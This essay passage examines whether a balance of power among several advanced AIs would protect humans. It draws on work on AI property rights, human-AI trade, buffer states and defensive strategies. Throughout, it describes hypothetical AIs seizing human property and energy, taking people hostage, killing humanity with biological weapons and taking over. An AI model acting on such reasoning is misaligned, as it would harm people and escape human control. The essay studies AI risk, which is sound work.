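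AIs that stop fighting each other may reach a peace that doesn't protect humans. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two AIs that agree not to touch each other's property without negotiating first. Neither has any reason to accept that most of the Earth belongs to humans if humans couldn't put up much of a fight. Other AIs wouldn't see an AI that took human property as a thief, just as people don't see a neighbor who takes eggs from a hen as a thief.

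AIs may also be able to bind themselves to a deal by inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a successor. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could take part, because people would be unlikely to design a trustworthy mind themselves or to tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

In their view, a law that left people owning nearly everything would be like a city charter that gave mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The human residents would soon change the rules, though nobody could predict the date.

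*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, argues that AIs might respect human property even when they could easily seize it, because each would fear being next if violent seizure became normal. Suppose ten AIs, ranked from strongest to weakest, share the world with people, who are weaker than any of them. If the AIs rob people, the tenth AI becomes the weakest party left. It should therefore object, and the ninth has a similar reason to support it.

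This fear protects people only if the AIs see no clear line between robbing people and robbing each other. A huge gap in ability between people and the weakest AI would be such a line, and so would the ability to take part in mutual inspection. Assadi's own proposal draws a line among AIs. In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says it makes little sense to give property rights to current models, and would reserve them for AIs with desires that persist across contexts. AIs could just as easily write a rule that excluded people.

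### Would trade keep people useful?

People would be safer if AIs gained more by trading with them than by robbing them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They use a game between humans and AIs to explain why this might prevent a war. Without trade, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Contracts allow many small deals, with each side gaining 3 per deal. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

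The result depends on how long trade is expected to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (counting later gains for less) and write that including it would generally just require more deals. But if each deal has a chance *d* of being the last, the expected gain from trading is 3/*d*, which is below 5,000 whenever *d* is above 0.06%. At one deal a day, that is about a 20% chance each year that trade ends. An AI that expected to stop needing people in two or three years would gain more by attacking, and it could collect the profits from trade until then.

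Salib and Goldstein argue that a superintelligent AI could still gain from trading with people, even if it could do everything better than they can, because of comparative advantage. For example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare a tax return in half an hour, but still hires an accountant for $300 because the lawyer can earn $500 in that time.

Similarly, an AI that wants to discover prime numbers and is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because steering repair robots would use up chip time. If it is short of energy instead, employing people makes no sense, since they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein conclude that such an AI would do the repairs itself and seize the world's power supply.

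A large gap in intelligence doesn't by itself rule out trade. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour. The main obstacle is that nobody can explain the job to the ants, whereas people and AIs can already talk to each other.

Still, comparative advantage shows only that trading is better than having nothing to do with each other, not that it is better than taking what the other side has. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But these groups were much closer in strength than people and superintelligent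 AIs would be.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat people with almost no loss or risk and had no use for their work. They think such an AI would have to be nearly omnipotent, and expect rights to help mainly with moderately powerful AIs. They would also deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. Superintelligent AIs in a lasting balance with each other would probably already be doing all of this, whether or not people allowed it. AI rights therefore look more useful in the years before superintelligence, when people could still enforce these limits.

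### What protects an AI may not protect a person

Defenses strong enough to protect the AIs from one another could still leave people exposed to all of them. An AI can lose nine-tenths of its machines and recover from a single copy, while people have no backups and need breathable air and farmland to survive.

| What protects an AI | Does it protect people? |
|---|---|
| Copies at thousands of sites | No, because each person exists only once |
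| Software without flaws | Only the machines that people depend on |
| Bunkers and undersea bases | A few people, for as long as their food lasts |
| The threat of retaliation | Only if an attack on people would trigger it |
| Distance in space | Not while nearly everyone lives on Earth |

Biological weapons are the clearest example of how a balance among AIs could fail to protect humans, since they kill people and leave computers unharmed. Two AIs that could never defeat each other might each be able to wipe out humanity in a month.

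Even AIs that have nothing against people could kill them by accident. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of long, inconclusive warfare. Suppose occasional fighting among AIs has a 1% chance each year of making the Earth uninhabitable. People would then have a 37% chance of surviving 100 years and a 10% chance of surviving about 230. Even if nothing else threatened them, their chance of lasting that long would be no better than with a single AI that had a 10% chance of being aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that frequent conflict could reverse their preference for several AIs.

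States have sometimes limited the damage of war by agreeing to spare cities, civilians or prisoners. In his paper on war between AIs and humans, Goldstein argues that such limits depend on similarities between the two sides, because each side spares the other's cities, for example, in return for having its own spared. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory. The problem seems worse when both sides are AIs, because neither has a population that the other could offer to spare. It would be less severe if each AI had people under its protection. Goldstein suggests giving AIs physical territory of their own, partly to create such a similarity.

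### Competition for land and energy

Peace among AIs might not save people either, because a growing AI economy would compete with them for land and energy. The world has roughly 16 million square kilometers of cropland, and the food people eat supplies them with less than one terawatt. Solar farms on the same land might generate about 160 terawatts, more than 40 times the world's current electricity use. An AI that wanted electricity would therefore see farming as a very wasteful use of sunlight.

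Salib and Goldstein expect a more capable AI to ease this conflict, for example by developing fusion power. Fusion would free the farmland, but all the energy it produced would end up as heat. If AIs on Earth released 1,200 terawatts, around 60 times humanity's present energy use, they would warm the planet about as much as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in six years.

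AIs could avoid the problem by moving their industry into space, where there is far more sunlight. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the sun's output, so they would lose almost nothing by leaving it alone. Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big* that losing so little is not a reason to spare the Earth. The same fraction of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, and he doesn't send $77 to everyone who asks. People couldn't count on buying their sunlight either, just as Arnault wouldn't pay $77 for a cookie, even if he wanted one, when he could buy one elsewhere for less.

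AIs with no interest in people would have no reason to spare the Earth. This argument is weaker if even one powerful AI does care about people, because its rivals would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone. Getting them to agree would be harder before the AIs had built much in space, because the Earth would still hold nearly all the land, metal and power plants they could use.

### Living under a patron

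If some of the AIs are aligned, people might survive as their dependents. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) uses cats as an example of how well a weak party can do. People give cats food, affection and often medical care, far more than anyone could have expected a thousand years ago. But people also cooperate to spay them, without cats having any influence over it. Humans under a kind AI could likewise be healthy and rich but have no say in its decisions about them.

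An aligned AI that protects people because it cares about them is also easier to threaten, since it might hand over chips to save a city. Its rivals would then have a reason to keep people alive as hostages and to threaten them again. The aligned AI could refuse to give in to any threat, which might discourage new ones, but people would suffer if a rival tested that policy.

The patron also negotiates on people's behalf, and it may trade away their interests to end a war. In the 1783 treaty that ended the American War of Independence, Britain gave the United States land where Britain's Native American allies lived, without consulting them. An AI that cared somewhat about people but much more about something else might make a similar deal.

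Depending on several AIs for protection would be less dangerous for humans than depending on one. If five AIs each had an independent 70% chance of remaining loyal to people for a century, there would be a 99.8% chance that at least one did. But a loyal AI might not be strong enough to protect anyone.

### What happened to buffer states

The fate of small countries between hostile great powers gives some idea of how the weak fare in a balance among the strong. In *State Death*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied two centuries of invasion and occupation and found that these buffer states were the most likely to disappear. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and grow stronger, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Poland's neighbors divided up all of its territory, and it disappeared from the map for over a century.

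Rival AIs could have the same worry about power plants and chip factories that humans control. Each AI might be content to leave them under human control if it were sure its rivals would too.

Commercial ties didn't protect weak states well. Fazal's article *The Return of Conquest?* reports that in the 18th and 19th centuries, African and Asian countries that had signed trade deals with imperial powers were more likely to disappear than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that hosted those powers' embassies and consulates. This suggests that recognition as a legitimate state mattered more than trade, though the two groups differed in many other ways. It is also some reason to doubt that trade with AIs would protect people without a wider acceptance that people have rights.

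Since 1945, violent conquest of whole states has been rare, which Fazal credits to a US-backed norm against conquest. The norm may even have helped territories that other states don't recognize. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo, a study by the political scientist Lemke found that the norm seems to have reduced the rate at which these territories cease to exist, and by more than it did for recognized states. People might similarly benefit from a rule among AIs without being parties to it, but some powerful AI would have to want the rule and enforce it.

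The comparison with buffer states probably understates the danger. When one state conquers another, most of the conquered people usually live on under the new government, because the conqueror wants their taxes and labor. An AI that took over human territory might not want either, so it might lack this reason to keep people alive.

### Should people strengthen defenses, accept one enforcer, or build nothing?

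Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in the essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that favor defense, such as secure software, vaccines and cleaner indoor air. He prefers this to plans that concentrate control of the strongest AI in a few hands. Better defenses would help people no matter who attacked them, so people wouldn't have to guess in advance which AI to trust. But the defenses have to work against every lethal kind of attack. If there were five kinds, and people had an independent 95% chance of stopping each, they would have about a 77% chance of stopping all five.

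David Matolcsi doubts that voters would accept the measures a purely defensive strategy might eventually require. He asked a prominent AI safety researcher how superintelligent AIs would protect people from biological weapons. The researcher first proposed large, comfortable bunkers, and then tiny robots injected into everyone's body. Matolcsi expects voters would rather stop anyone from building the weapons, which requires somebody with the power to stop them.

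Millidge also describes what he calls a paradox. Many measures that stop a misaligned AI from harming people would also stop an aligned AI from removing its misaligned rivals. These measures make a world of several AIs more likely, whether or not that is safer. Suppose that with weak defenses the first AI defeats all others, and people survive only if it is aligned, which has probability *a*. With strong defenses, a balance forms and people survive with probability *b*. Strong defenses are then worth having only if *b* is greater than *a*. If *a* is 10%, *b* only has to exceed 10%. If alignment research raised *a* to 60%, *b* would have to exceed 60%, although the same research should also raise *b* by making more of the rivals friendly.

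Millidge concludes from the same reasoning that if the first AI is likely to be misaligned, a developer that can't win the race may still help by staying close behind, because a shorter lead gives the first AI less time to take over. This assumes that the extra competition doesn't make every developer more careless, which would lower both *a* and *b*.

Defenses that protect people directly largely avoid the paradox. Vaccines, air filters and stores of food don't protect a misaligned AI's data centers, but secure software can protect a hostile AI as well as a hospital. People who don't know whether the first AI will be aligned therefore have more reason to start with the measures that help only people.

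Matolcsi expects a single military power in the end and asks what it should do after winning. He thinks large numbers of AIs no smarter than very capable people could probably disarm hostile states, keep the peace and prevent anyone from building superintelligence. In his view, the winner should then stop making its AIs smarter for a long time. Enforcing a few rules takes less wisdom than designing a series of ever more intelligent successors, so people have a better chance of building AIs they can trust to do it. To prevent permanent stagnation, he suggests setting dates in advance, such as resuming AI development after 100 years and sending out the first colony ship after 200 unless 80% of the population votes against it.

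This plan would end the danger of war between AIs, but nobody could correct the enforcer if it went wrong. Its AIs might be misaligned, or the people in charge of them might care more about keeping power than about the rules. Matolcsi himself calls the prospect alarming and would prefer that countries agree to pause AI development sooner.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention two options that their model leaves out. People could decide never to build AIs that plan strategically and seek power, or they could learn to detect and disable any that might threaten them. The first option would have to withstand strong economic and military incentives, and the second requires solving technical problems that nobody has solved yet. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people back off from AI, work on making humans more intelligent instead, and let those smarter humans sort out the problem.

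A ban on superintelligent AIs would spare people from guessing whether one or several would be safer, but it would need inspections in every country that could build them. If the ban had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would have a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. The yearly risk would probably rise as better chips and algorithms allowed smaller groups to build a forbidden AI. Even a ban that eventually failed could give researchers decades to work on alignment, if it allowed them to study weaker systems.
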